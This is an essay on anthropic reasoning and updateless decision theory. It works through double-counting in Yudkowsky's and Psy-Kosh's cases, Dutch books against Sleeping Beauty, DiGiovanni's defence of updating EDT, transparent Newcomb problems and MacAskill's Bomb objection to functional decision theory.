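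Yudkowsky first suspected that the problem came from adding up the gains of a varying number of friends, so he replaced the money with a single payoff for the whole group. If everyone in a green room agrees, the researchers create one paperclip if the coin landed heads and destroy three if it landed tails. An agent who only wants paperclips still reverses her plan, because the deal is worth 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 paperclips before she updates and 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 after. Yudkowsky concluded that agents who foresee such cases will alter themselves to stop updating on anthropic evidence.

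### Twenty people and two buckets

A forum member writing as Psy-Kosh replied that the case needs no copies. In Psy-Kosh's version, twenty ordinary people meet and discuss their strategy. One bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, and another holds 18 red and 2 green. A coin toss decides which bucket they use. Each person draws a marble without looking and keeps it. Everyone with a green marble then gets Yudkowsky's offer.

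The numbers are the same, but nobody comes into existence during the game, and everyone knows who they are and what time it is. Under the ordinary rule for learning from a sample, a woman who draws a green marble should give heads a credence of 9/10. If the conflict were a reason not to update on anthropic evidence, it would be an equally good reason not to update on marbles, as Yudkowsky accepted.

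The marble example also shows what updating leaves out. Suppose one of the twenty people is named Alice, and everyone with a green marble will say yes.

| Alice's marble | Coin | Probability | Group's total | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Heads | 0.45 | +$12 | +$5.40 |
| Green | Tails | 0.05 | −$52 | −$2.60 |
| Red | Heads | 0.05 | +$12 | +$0.60 |
| Red | Tails | 0.45 | −$52 | −$23.40 |

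The contributions add up to −$20. When Alice draws a green marble, she rules out the last two rows. The other two together contribute $2.80, and since their combined probability was 1/2, updating doubles this to $5.60. But if she takes her own yes as a sign that people with green marbles generally say yes, her reasoning also applies in the rows she has ruled out, where other people hold the green marbles and lose the group a lot of money.

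Alice's figure of $5.60 is correct. If the group plays many times and always accepts, it will gain an average of $5.60 in the rounds in which Alice, or any other given person, draws green. Yet it will lose an average of $20 a round overall. The averages differ because a round that gains money counts toward the averages of the 18 people who draw green in it, while a round that loses money counts toward the averages of only two.

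### Counting the deciders twice

Let *n*(*w*) be the number of people in world *w* who get the offer, and *V*(*w*) what the whole group receives there if they accept. The policy of accepting is worth Σ*w* *P*(*w*) · *V*(*w*). In both of these cases, someone who gets the offer has a posterior probability for *w* of *P*(*w*) · *n*(*w*) / *m*, where *m* is the average number of people who get it. If she then multiplies by the group's whole payoff, she gets

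Σ*w* *P*(*w*) · *n*(*w*) · *V*(*w*) / *m*.

The updating agent's calculation includes the factor *n*(*w*) because she is more likely to get the offer in a world where many people do. The value of the policy doesn't include this factor. Those people together make one decision, with one payoff, but each of them attributes the whole payoff to her own choice. The agent therefore gives heads nine times as much weight as tails, although the group faces the decision once whichever way the coin lands.

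Nick Bostrom suggested that the deciders should divide the responsibility. After heads, each is responsible for 1/18 of the result, and after tails for 1/2. Saying yes is then worth

0.9 × ($12/18) − 0.1 × ($52/2) = $0.60 − $2.60 = −$2,

so they refuse. For the paperclips, the same calculation gives 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.1. Dividing *V*(*w*) by *n*(*w*) cancels the extra factor exactly, which leaves the value of the policy divided by *m*. Here *m* is 10, and −$20 divided by 10 is −$2.

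Yudkowsky disliked the suggestion, and its account of responsibility is odd. The deal needs everyone's consent, so either of the two deciders after tails could have saved the group $52 by refusing, yet under the rule she is responsible for only half of that. The rule also can't help in counterfactual mugging, because the world with the prize has no deciders to share the responsibility, and updating has already set that world's probability to zero.

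The credence of 9/10 gives the right answer in other bets on the same draw, so it isn't at fault. Suppose each person with a green marble may make a private bet, winning $10 if the coin landed heads and losing $10 if it landed tails. A policy of betting is worth ½ × $180 − ½ × $20 = $80 to the group, so they should all bet. Or suppose the researchers pick one of the twenty at random and, if her marble is green, make the original group offer to her alone. Beforehand, a plan to accept is worth ½ × 0.9 × $12 − ½ × 0.1 × $52 = $2.80. She has an even chance of getting the offer, and once she gets it, accepting is worth $5.60. The plan and the updated calculation agree because there is at most one decider, whichever way the coin lands.

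A follower of CDT may either accept or refuse Yudkowsky's offer. If she expects everyone else to say yes, her answer decides whether the bet goes ahead, and she prefers $5.60 to nothing. If she expects them all to refuse, her answer makes no difference, so she may as well refuse too. Both policies therefore pass the CDT thirder's test, as in the games where Beauty gets stuck with a bad policy. If each decider says yes with probability *q*, the policy is worth 6*q*¹⁸ − 26*q*², which has local peaks of zero at *q* = 0 and −20 at *q* = 1.

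A little uncertainty about whether the others will refuse gives her a reason to refuse. Suppose each of them says yes only 1% of the time. Her answer matters only if all the others say yes. The chance of that is 1 in 100 after tails, when there is one other decider, and 1 in 10³⁴ after heads, when there are 17. She should therefore decide as if the coin had landed tails, whatever her credence in heads.

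### The calculator and the lottery ticket

Double counting can also occur when the number of people is the same in every possible world and each makes a separate bet. In Paul Christiano's example, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses, you initially think a mathematical statement has a 50% chance of being true. Your calculator, which randomly gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, displays "true". Somebody then offers you a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence you should decline, since the bet's expected value is $0.99 − $10 = −$9.01.

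Christiano then supposes that the universe is so big that *N* copies of you face this choice, that you follow EDT, and that you care about the total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99*N* copies have seen "true" and will bet as you do. If it is false, only 0.01*N* have. Your expected total is therefore

0.99 × 0.99*N* × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01*N* × $1,000 = about $0.88*N*,

so you bet. You would do so even if you stood to lose $9,800 for the chance of winning $1. But under the prior, the policy of betting whenever the calculator displays "true" is worth ½ × 0.99*N* − ½ × $10*N*, a loss of about $4.50 for every copy. You have used the calculator's reliability once to reach your credence and again to count how many copies are betting with you.

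Christiano concludes that followers of EDT should calculate with their prior and not update. Some of his readers suggested instead that you also treat your choice as linked to those of the copies who saw "false" and would bet that the statement is false. The total is then a loss of $9.01*N* whether or not the statement is true, so you decline the bet. But in Conitzer's coloured rooms, Beauty loses because she links her choice to choices she would make after a different but symmetrical observation. A follower of EDT who updates in the usual way therefore needs such links to avoid the bad bet on the calculator, but must do without them to avoid the bad bet on the rooms.

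A thirder who follows EDT can seem to improve her luck by making copies of herself. Suppose she has $10 for charity. She can donate it or buy a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100, which she would also donate. If she buys the ticket and wins, she plans to create 1,000 copies of herself in her present state of mind. There would then be 1,001 people with her experience after a win and one after a loss. Under SIA, winning has a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01 and losing has a weight of 0.99, so she is 91% confident of winning and expects to donate $91. But the plan raises only $1 on average, compared with $10 if she donates the money directly, because the copies make her more confident that she is someone who has won without changing the lottery's odds.

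### Two Dutch books

Briggs used the same mistake to construct a Dutch book against a thirder who follows EDT. A bookmaker offers Beauty a bet on the coin on Sunday and another at each waking. The amounts are in dollars, and ε is a small sum, perhaps ten cents, that makes each bet slightly attractive.

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | 15 + 2ε | −15 + ε |
| At each waking | −20 + ε | 5 + ε |

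On Sunday she gives heads a credence of 1/2, so the first bet is worth (3/2)ε to her and she accepts it. When she wakes, her credence in tails is 2/3, and she reasons that if the coin landed tails she takes the second bet twice. She values it at

⅓(−20 + ε) + ⅔ · 2(5 + ε) = (5/3)ε,

and accepts it as well. If the coin landed heads, she wins 15 + 2ε and loses 20 − ε. If it landed tails, she loses 15 − ε and wins 10 + 2ε. Either way she ends up with −5 + 3ε. Risking 20 to win 5 is the same as paying 4/5 for a tails coupon, which is this Beauty's break-even price.

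| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline both bets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunday bet only | 15 + 2ε | −15 + ε | (3/2)ε |
| Waking bet only | −20 + ε | 10 + 2ε | −5 + (3/2)ε |
| Both bets | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

The best policy is to take the Sunday bet and decline the other. An updateless Beauty does this, and so do a thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT. She still loses nearly 15 if the coin lands tails, but she is equally likely to win slightly more than that on heads.

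A halfer who follows CDT fails in the opposite way, because she doesn't count the second tails waking. Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, had already argued for thirding by constructing a Dutch book against her.

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | −15 + 2ε | 15 + ε |
| At each waking | 10 + ε | −10 + ε |

She again values the Sunday bet at (3/2)ε. On waking, she gives heads a credence of 1/2 and considers only the current bet, which is worth ½(10 + ε) + ½(−10 + ε) = ε, so she accepts it. After heads, she has −15 + 2ε from the first bet and 10 + ε from the second. After tails, she has 15 + ε from the first and loses 20 − 2ε on the second because she takes it twice. Her total is −5 + 3ε in both cases. A halfer who follows EDT accounts for losing twice after tails, so she values the waking bet at ½(10 + ε) − ½(20 − 2ε) = −5 + (3/2)ε and declines it. *Sleeping Beauty,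 Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares her situation to a prisoner's dilemma against her own clone, in which EDT recommends cooperating.

These Dutch books require the bookmaker to know no more than Beauty does, because someone who knew the result of a race could take money from anyone, however sensible their credences. Hitchcock's bookmaker therefore sleeps and wakes when Beauty does and takes the same drug, so he has to offer the same bet at every waking.

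Joseph Halpern's proposed Dutch book against thirders fails this requirement. Its second bet loses about 20 on heads and wins about 10 on tails, and the book guarantees a loss only if Beauty takes that bet exactly once. If the bookmaker offers the bet only on Monday, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so she gives heads a credence of 1/2 and declines. If he offers it at every waking, she wins about 20 on it after tails and makes a net gain.

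### The argument from dynamic consistency

These cases are the main support for the following argument.

1. If an agent's values haven't changed, and she has learned only what her plan already allowed for, she should still want to do what the plan prescribed.
2. An agent who updates and then chooses the best available act will sometimes want to do something else.
3. An agent who does what the best policy under her prior prescribes never will.
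4. She should therefore choose in the second way.

On Sunday, Briggs's Beauty can see that the waking bets will cost her 5 − (3/2)ε on average, whether or not she takes the Sunday bet. So she should be willing to pay the bookmaker nearly $5 to stay away for the rest of the week. If someone would pay to be prevented from using a decision method later, that counts against the method.

The two Dutch books alone do not establish the argument's conclusion, because Beauty can keep updating and still be dynamically consistent in both if she combines thirding with CDT or halfing with EDT. Yudkowsky's copies can avoid inconsistency in a similar way. Some copies are in green rooms whichever way the coin lands, so a double halfer keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads, values saying yes at −$20 and refuses.

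In Psy-Kosh's version, Alice can avoid the conflict by adjusting her credence only if she denies that a marble is evidence about the bucket it came from. She observes that *Alice* drew a green marble, an observation nobody else can share and one that is nine times as likely after heads. Even a double halfer must therefore move to 9/10, and if she thinks the others will reason as she does, she accepts the bet. She can keep that credence and still refuse the bet, but only by not choosing the act that looks best to her given that credence.

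The first premise is the one to doubt. One of Yudkowsky's early readers objected that game theory is full of plans people no longer want to carry out when the time comes, and that nobody blames Bayes' rule for them. A father who threatens to cancel the family holiday hopes the threat will make his children behave. If they misbehave anyway, he would rather go on holiday, but he doesn't conclude that he was wrong to update on their misbehaviour. He wishes he could have bound himself beforehand. Perhaps Beauty and Alice should also wish they could have bound themselves, rather than conclude that they shouldn't update.

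### In defence of updating

Anthony DiGiovanni takes this position in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. A follower of EDT picks the best act available to her at the time, and making a commitment is an act. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she compares the policies using her Sunday credence, sees that taking both bets is a sure loss, and commits to the first bet alone. When she wakes, her credence in tails rises to 2/3, but her commitment rules out the waking bet. She therefore avoids the sure loss while still updating and following EDT.

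If she can't bind herself, or didn't think to, DiGiovanni holds that she is right to take the second bet. She now believes tails is likely enough to make it worthwhile, whether or not she took the first. The two bets together guarantee a loss, but she never chooses between taking both and taking neither, because the first is already settled when she decides on the second.

DiGiovanni treats counterfactual mugging the same way. An agent who could commit to a policy beforehand should commit to paying, but one who is "born into" the problem, and learns of it only after the coin has landed, should refuse. By then one of the two worlds doesn't exist, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to act as if it did. This view has a precedent in time-slice rationality, a theory the philosopher Brian Hedden defended in 2015.

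His other main argument is that choosing credences to avoid Dutch books would make beliefs about facts depend on decision theory and ethics. Most people who have thought about CDT and EDT are unsure which is right, so they would have to adjust their credence in heads as they became more or less convinced by arguments about Newcomb's problem. They would also have to adjust it according to how much they cared about their copies, since double counting harms only those who add up everyone's winnings. DiGiovanni knows of no other subject on which someone's view of the facts should depend on her ethics in this way.

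He adds that refusing to update can also lead to a bad policy. Suppose ten people with the same thoughts close their eyes, and a host picks one at random and tosses a coin. The host puts a red jacket on only that person if the coin lands heads, and on all ten if it lands tails. Each person in a red jacket may then take a bet that wins $6 on heads and loses $1 on tails.

A woman finds that she is wearing a red jacket. She reasons that somebody was bound to be wearing one, so she has learned nothing about the coin. If she also considers only her own winnings, she values the bet at ½ × $6 − ½ × $1 = $2.50 and takes it. But a policy of taking it costs each person 20 cents on average, because the chance that the coin lands heads *and* she gets the jacket is 1/20. Someone who updates by SIA gives heads a credence of 1/11, values the bet at about −36 cents, and declines.

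### Replies on behalf of the policy

The last two arguments don't apply to an agent who follows the policy formula. She needn't change her credence to suit her decision theory, because she doesn't bet on her waking credence. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the choice of anthropic rule makes no difference to an updateless follower of EDT. He also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is surprised that people change their beliefs to fit the bets they want to make, when they could simply make those bets, as an updateless agent does. The updateless agent also declines the bet in the red jacket, since the policy of taking it loses money for each person and for the group.

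The remaining claim is that an agent need not defer to her earlier standpoint. This has force in counterfactual mugging, where the agent knows how the coin landed, but it fits Beauty less well. When she wakes, she hasn't ruled out heads or tails, so her Sunday calculation included only worlds that she still thinks are possible. If she is a thirder, her probabilities change only because she is now asking where in those worlds she is. It is hard to see why that should make her want a pair of bets that loses about $5 whichever way the coin landed.

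DiGiovanni's answer must be that the agent wants only the second bet, not the pair. But she knows that she takes that bet twice if the coin landed tails, and that an observer who gave heads its known chance of 1/2 would calculate its expected total payoff as −5 + (3/2)ε. This seems to me the more relevant figure for someone who only wants to make as much money as possible from the whole experiment.

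His defence is more convincing for Alice, who did rule something out when she drew a green marble. If she and the others can talk beforehand, as in Psy-Kosh's version, they commit to refusing and no conflict arises. If a stranger hands out the marbles without warning, DiGiovanni's EDT agents will accept and lose $20 a round on average, while an updateless group will refuse even if its members have never met.

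Dai raised a different problem in the discussion of DiGiovanni's post. He argued that an agent often can't commit to a specific policy in advance, because she expects to understand the problem better later. Her best option is to make herself updateless and stop giving extra weight to the interests of whoever "I" turns out to be. Most agents who can do this will, and their descendants will inherit the change. So if updating is correct, almost nobody will be doing it, which Dai finds strange. DiGiovanni doesn't find it strange. He replied that those agents refuse to update because their predecessors bound them, and that nobody has bound him.

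Dai then challenged DiGiovanni on the timing. Suppose you resolve today that if you ever become updateless, you will use the probabilities you have today. When that happens, you may think that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had heard of the idea, and that it is only an accident that you hadn't. You could correct the accident by acting as if you had made it then. Meacham's advice to do whatever you *would have* wanted to bind yourself to do also supports this. DiGiovanni answered that there is nothing to correct, because although a hypothetical earlier self might call it a mistake, he doesn't have that self's perspective.

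### Four reasons to act as the theory prescribes

DiGiovanni and Dai could not refute each other, because DiGiovanni starts from the agent's present beliefs and Dai doubts that those beliefs deserve special weight. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a 2023 forum post, shares DiGiovanni's starting point. People aren't born updateless, and an updateless act usually looks bad given their present beliefs. The post therefore examines what could motivate such a person to act updatelessly, and finds that different reasons apply to different cases.

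One way to avoid this conflict is commitment. Since you can't foresee every problem, you may resolve once and for all to do whatever you would now want to have committed to. This is relatively uncontroversial, but it doesn't help someone whose problem began before she made the resolution. It also works differently under CDT and EDT. Suppose Omega predicted your response to counterfactual mugging last week and you made your resolution yesterday. A resolution made on CDT's grounds gives you no reason to pay, because it can't have caused the prediction. One made on EDT's grounds may give you a reason, because becoming a person who pays is evidence that Omega predicted you would pay.

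Someone might instead care about what happens in other worlds. If she thinks that these worlds really exist and that her choice has a bearing on them, she can pay Omega without having resolved to do so earlier, as long as she finds it likely enough that the coin landed the other way in one of them. An orthodox follower of CDT doesn't have this reason to pay, because her payment has no effects in another world.

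A follower of CDT can instead argue, following Taylor, that she may be Omega's simulation. *Disentangling four motivations* accepts that this argument can apply to someone born into the problem, but warns of complications. A simulation simple enough to run may not choose exactly as she would. Omega could also change the simulated agent's goals. If she wants paperclips, Omega might simulate an agent who reasons as she does but wants staplers, and who wouldn't give up anything for paperclips. And she would need an anthropic credence to judge how likely she is to be the simulation, which brings back the dispute that the policy formula was meant to avoid.

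The remaining route is to reject the alternatives. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* argues that most of the case for updateless decision theory rests on the doubtful assumptions behind anthropic reasoning and the Dutch books that result from combining it with the wrong decision theory. One reader replied that anyone who forms credences must make such assumptions, because she has to decide how likely it was, in each possible world, that she would exist and observe what she does. That is right about credences, but an updateless agent can bet without answering that question. She does have to start from a prior, and the post lists the choice of prior among the theory's unsolved problems.

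## The comparison with taking one box when both are transparent

Carlsmith's example of someone who simply makes the choice she wants to make comes from a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An updateless agent is harder to defend there than in Beauty's case, because the agent takes only one box even though she can see what is in both.

### The player's four policies

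You see $1,000 in a small box and $1,000,000 in a large one, and you may take both boxes or only the large one. A predictor put the million there because it predicted that you would take only the large box if you saw the million in it. If it had predicted that you would take both, it would have left the large box empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whether you are disposed to take one box or both.

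A policy also has to cover what you would do if you found the large box empty.

| On seeing the million | On seeing the large box empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand | Take the thousand | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Leave the thousand | Leave the thousand | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the thousand | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
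| Take both | Leave the thousand | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

An updateless agent follows the policy in the first row. She leaves the thousand when she sees the million. In the rare cases when the large box is empty, she takes the thousand, because no prediction depends on that choice.

The best policy depends on how the prediction is worded. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a version in which a demon predicts whether you will take one box or two, without reference to what you see. Either prediction would then come true under the first policy in the table and turn out false under the last. If the demon leaves the large box empty whenever both predictions would come true, you do better with a policy of always leaving the thousand, which requires being willing to walk away with nothing when you see that the large box is empty.

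In either version, a follower of CDT who sees the million compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. So does a follower of EDT. In the original problem she takes one box because doing so is evidence of a million she can't see. Here she already sees the million, so leaving the thousand is evidence only that she will be $1,000 poorer. Both therefore follow the policy in the third row and usually find the large box empty.

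In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) calls such cases "open" Newcomb problems and traces them to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In their variant, the player takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and only then decides whether to take the thousand too. Gibbard and Harper used it to answer people who defend EDT by saying that its followers get rich, since in this variant they also end up poor.

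Greene argues that several well-known puzzles about promises have the same structure. In one, from Derek Parfit, a man whose car has broken down in the desert offers a passing driver a reward, which he can pay only after he gets home. Suppose the reward is $1,000, the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him, and the driver is 90% likely to rescue him if he would pay and 10% likely if he wouldn't. A policy of paying is worth 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100, and a policy of not paying is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. But once he is home, paying gets him nothing, so followers of CDT and EDT both keep the money. Parfit imagined that the man couldn't lie convincingly. Greene points out that the driver's ability to predict him is what matters, because a driver who expected him to change his mind wouldn't care what he sincerely believed in the desert.

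### Leaving the thousand without changing one's mind

A player who wants to leave the thousand could look for a theory of evidence on which she can't tell what is in the large box, and then reason as if it were opaque. Carlsmith (2021) thought she should simply leave the thousand, and suggested treating anthropic bets the same way. A thirder who follows EDT can then keep her credence and still refuse to pay more than 67p for the tails coupon.

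Changing the credence may not prevent overpaying. In a variant due to the philosophers Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius, the researchers wake Beauty on both days whichever way the coin lands, but on Tuesday they ring a bell if it landed heads. Suppose they sell coupons only when no bell rings. Under SSA, each of the four possible wakings has a probability of 1/4, and hearing no bell leaves three of them equally likely. Even a believer in SSA then gives heads a credence of 1/3, and if she follows EDT she pays up to 4/5. Under the best policy, she would still pay only up to 2/3, because she buys one coupon after heads and two after tails. If she had adopted SSA to avoid overpaying, she would have to change her theory of evidence again.

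Carlsmith distinguishes two things that a person who acts on the policy might mean. One is that she is practically certain the large box is full and is leaving the thousand anyway. The other is that talk about what she believes is in the boxes is only another way of describing what she does, or at least isn't important. He associates the second view with Armstrong's approach. He prefers the first because asking what is true and deciding what to do seem to him different activities.

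The second reading is hard to maintain in front of an open box. Suppose a bystander who can't see the boxes offers the player a bet on whether the large one is full. She should bet heavily that it is, since a policy of doing so whenever she sees a million wins every time. Yet she leaves the thousand, as she might if she couldn't see inside. No single degree of belief about the box describes both acts, but they make sense together if she believes what she sees and follows a policy. It is easier to apply the second reading to Beauty, who can't see anything that settles how the coin landed. (Whether a credence is ever more than a way of betting is a separate question.)

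### How far Beauty resembles the player

The analogy shows that someone can follow a policy without revising her beliefs to match it, but it doesn't give her a reason to follow the policy. The reasons for following it differ between the two cases.

In the box case, everyone agrees about the contents, and the player follows the policy despite knowing what they are. Beauty's credence is disputed, but she can use the policy to decide what to buy without settling the dispute. Often the policy doesn't change her decision. A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT both pay 67p without considering policies.

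When the policy does override an updating Beauty, following it is less demanding than taking one box when both are transparent. The thirder who follows EDT and declines a coupon at 75p has only weighed two possibilities differently, and she doesn't know whether she has given up money, because the coin may have landed heads. The player who takes one transparent box knows that she is giving up exactly $1,000.

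The policies also affect the payoffs in different ways. The player's policy gains its advantage through a prediction, and someone who would take both boxes loses out mainly when she sees no million. If the million were there for a reason unconnected with her, an updateless agent would take both boxes too. Beauty's price does not depend on a predictor. It is above 50p because she herself buys a second coupon after tails.

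A person could therefore accept the policy price for Beauty and still take both boxes. The reverse is harder, because anyone who would follow a policy of leaving $1,000 that she can see has little reason to object when the same way of choosing leads her to decline a coupon at 75p. So the analogy may reassure people who already want to leave the $1,000, but it gives people who would take both boxes no reason to distrust policies in Beauty's case.

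### A player who may be part of the prediction

As in counterfactual mugging, updating agents may do what the policy prescribes if they think they could be the predictor's simulation. In the version in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Omega first runs a perfect simulation of you in front of two full boxes. If the simulated player leaves the smaller sum, Omega gives the real you two full boxes; otherwise, the real you finds the large box empty. If you are the simulated player, there is no money in front of you, and your choice determines what the real player will find.

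Suppose you follow CDT, use SIA, care only about how much the real player gets, and expect to leave the thousand. The simulated player and the real one both see full boxes, so you are equally likely to be either.

| Act now | If you are simulated, the real player gets | If you are real, you get | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |

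If you instead expect to take both boxes, only the simulated player will ever see a full large box, so you should be sure you are simulated. You then leave the thousand so that the real player finds the million. Unlike Beauty pressing buttons, you can't get stuck with the worse policy. An EDT agent with the same concern for the real player also leaves the thousand, because taking both would be evidence that the real player will find the large box empty.

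If you expect to leave the thousand and have a credence of *p* that you are simulated, leaving it now gains $999,000 with probability *p* and loses $1,000 otherwise, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above one in a thousand. With these sums, the exact anthropic credence hardly matters.

If you know that the predictor uses simulations, you have evidence that the box you see may not be real, and so a reason to doubt its contents. The trick that Carlsmith rejects also makes you doubt a box you can see, but there you decide that you are probably simulated only because you would like to leave the thousand, which is bending your beliefs to suit your choice.

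The reasoning fails if you care only about yourself. A simulated player who is about to be switched off gains nothing from either choice, so a selfish follower of CDT considers only the case in which she is real, and takes both boxes. The reasoning also fails if the predictor doesn't create anyone who could have your experience, for example if it bases its prediction on your genes or on what similar people have done. The policy calculation is the same for any method of prediction, as long as the prediction still depends on the policy.

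*CDT=EDT=UDT* explains why an agent who plays repeatedly against a perfect predictor can fail to learn from experience what to do. The agent sees a full large box only in rounds where it leaves the smaller sum, so it never observes what happens when it sees a full box and takes both. If it starts out convinced that taking both would be wonderful, no observation will correct it, and it will keep finding the large box empty. The post suggests that the agent could work out what its own algorithm does on seeing a full box and compare the result with what it finds. It would then notice that the box is empty in exactly the rounds where it would have taken both. The author hadn't managed to turn this into a working method of learning.

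### Certain death to save $100

The main objection to leaving the thousand is that the agent knowingly takes less. The philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill have raised this objection against functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares write that an FDT agent considers which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, instead of considering its physical acts. It therefore takes into account what a predictor would have done if the output had been different, even when it can see what the predictor did. An updateless agent does the same when it still considers worlds that its observation has ruled out, so the objection also applies to updateless decision theory.

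MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act that brings you the most when you are certain what situation you are in and what each act will bring you. MacAskill presents it as a constraint on any plausible decision theory, and uses a case called Bomb to illustrate what goes wrong when a theory violates it.

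You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to find out which box you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and put nothing in Left if she predicted you would take Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. In a note, she explains that she predicted you would take Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict you again.

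Suppose the simulated player also saw a bomb and a note. Let *D* be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for you as this death.

| Policy on seeing the bomb | Usual result | Result if the predictor errs | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty, and you pay nothing | You burn to death | 10⁻²⁴ × *D* |
| Take Right | You pay $100 | Left is empty, and you can take it for nothing | Almost exactly $100 |

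If your death is as bad as losing a trillion dollars, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a trillionth of a dollar. It is the better policy unless your death is worse than losing about $10²⁶. An updateless agent who finds the bomb therefore takes Left and burns to death. Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100 if they are certain that they are real and that the bomb is there.

As with the transparent boxes, an updateless agent's choice depends on what the simulated player saw. If she saw Left empty, the predictor learned only what you do when there is no bomb. Your choice when you see a bomb then affects only your own survival, so an updateless agent takes Right.

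Thinking that you might be the simulation helps less in this case. Suppose you follow CDT, care only about the real player, and expect to take Right. The simulated player and the real one then both see bombs, so taking Left is equally likely to kill you or to save the real player $100, and you take Right. If you instead expect to take Left, the real player will almost never see a bomb, so when you see one you are almost certainly simulated, and you take Left. Both policies therefore pass the CDT thirder's test. MacAskill's player, however, is certain of not being the simulation. One could object that a good reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact, but MacAskill replies that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

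Realistic doubts about the predictor would also change the policy calculation. Suppose there is a small prior chance *d* that she is a fraud who puts a bomb in Left at random half the time, and that your death is as bad as losing $10 million. A policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of about *d* × ½ × $10 million. This is worse than paying $100 if *d* is above 1 in 50,000, a modest doubt about a stranger who claims to err once in 10²⁴ predictions. Some of the horror at taking Left may come from this doubt. MacAskill can fairly ask readers to set it aside, and those who manage to will probably still feel the horror.

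### What counts as doing well

Schwarz gives a case with lower stakes. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting how people respond and is unlikely to approach anyone who would refuse. You are certain you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz says you should obviously pay.

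Whether an updateless agent agrees depends on how accurate the blackmailer's predictions are. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000. If he is right 99% of the time, paying costs 99 cents on average and refusing costs $10,000, so she pays. Refusing is the better policy only if he wrongly approaches fewer than about one refuser in a million. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, part of an exchange between two forum members, the error rate is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Refusing then has a negligible expected cost, and the post concludes that refusing is correct. It also responds to the objection that the blackmail has already happened, arguing that the decision is first made in the blackmailer's head when he predicts it, and that a decision to refuse would almost certainly have kept him away.

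Bomb involves the same kind of improbability, since someone who would take Left finds a bomb there only once in 10²⁴ times. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* rejects the charge that taking Left is a bizarre recommendation, and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* emphasizes that the agent and the predictor are computing the same function. But you know that if you take Left and burn, you and the predictor gave different answers, and the link that justifies the policy has failed on this occasion. The defender can say only that this almost never happens to people who choose as you do. Schwarz answers the same point about blackmail by saying that avoiding the blackmail is no longer one of your options. He also concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

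The two sides measure success differently. Among players who see the million, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who don't. Among all players who enter, those who would leave the thousand average $990,010, and those who would take both average $11,000. Schwarz accepts that comparing all players makes sense for an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. But if somebody rewards followers of CDT and punishes followers of FDT, the engineer should build a follower of CDT.

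Schwarz also suggests designing an agent who follows CDT but has a strong sense of pride, and so may prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer. Given those preferences, refusing has the best consequences, and blackmailers have no reason to approach the agent. This agent would still take both transparent boxes, which Schwarz doesn't mind because such boxes practically never turn up. His proposal explains how refusing blackmail could have evolved, but only by changing what the agent wants, so it can't help someone who wants only money and has to decide whether a policy is worth following.

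MacAskill also distinguishes judging acts from judging ways of choosing them. A chess player may play better by following a rule such as not bringing her queen out early, even if the rule sometimes forbids the winning move. Similarly, taking Left could be the best policy to have even though the act of taking Left is a terrible mistake.

Barnett defends moving from the policy to the act by arguing that a policy is only a list of what an agent does in each problem, so someone who is free to choose the act is also free to choose that entry in the list. Leaving the thousand therefore means choosing to be, and to have been, the kind of agent whom the predictor expected to leave it. Barnett admits that, on this theory, one should act as one would have wanted to commit oneself to act, and gives an example where that sounds wrong. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. Last year you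 could have registered in advance for a $100 discount, but you don't remember whether you did.

Registering would have been sensible because it would have made the membership worth $50 more than its price. If *p* is your credence that you did register, joining now is worth $50*p* − $50(1 − *p*) = $100*p* − $50, so you should join only if *p* is above 1/2. It would be foolish to join just because you ought to have registered. An updateless agent can agree, because the gym's discount depends on a form, regardless of whether you would join without one, whereas the million depends on what you would do. This answers the gym example, but it doesn't show that the player should still care about the prediction after she has seen its result.

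Some people recommend leaving decision theory out of it. The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* treats the policy's advice as cooperation with your past self, and describes this framing as less counterintuitive and likely to lead to the same choices. It works for the man in the desert, who knew about the reward before he had to pay it. Like resolute choice, it works less well if you first hear of the predictor when you read her note.

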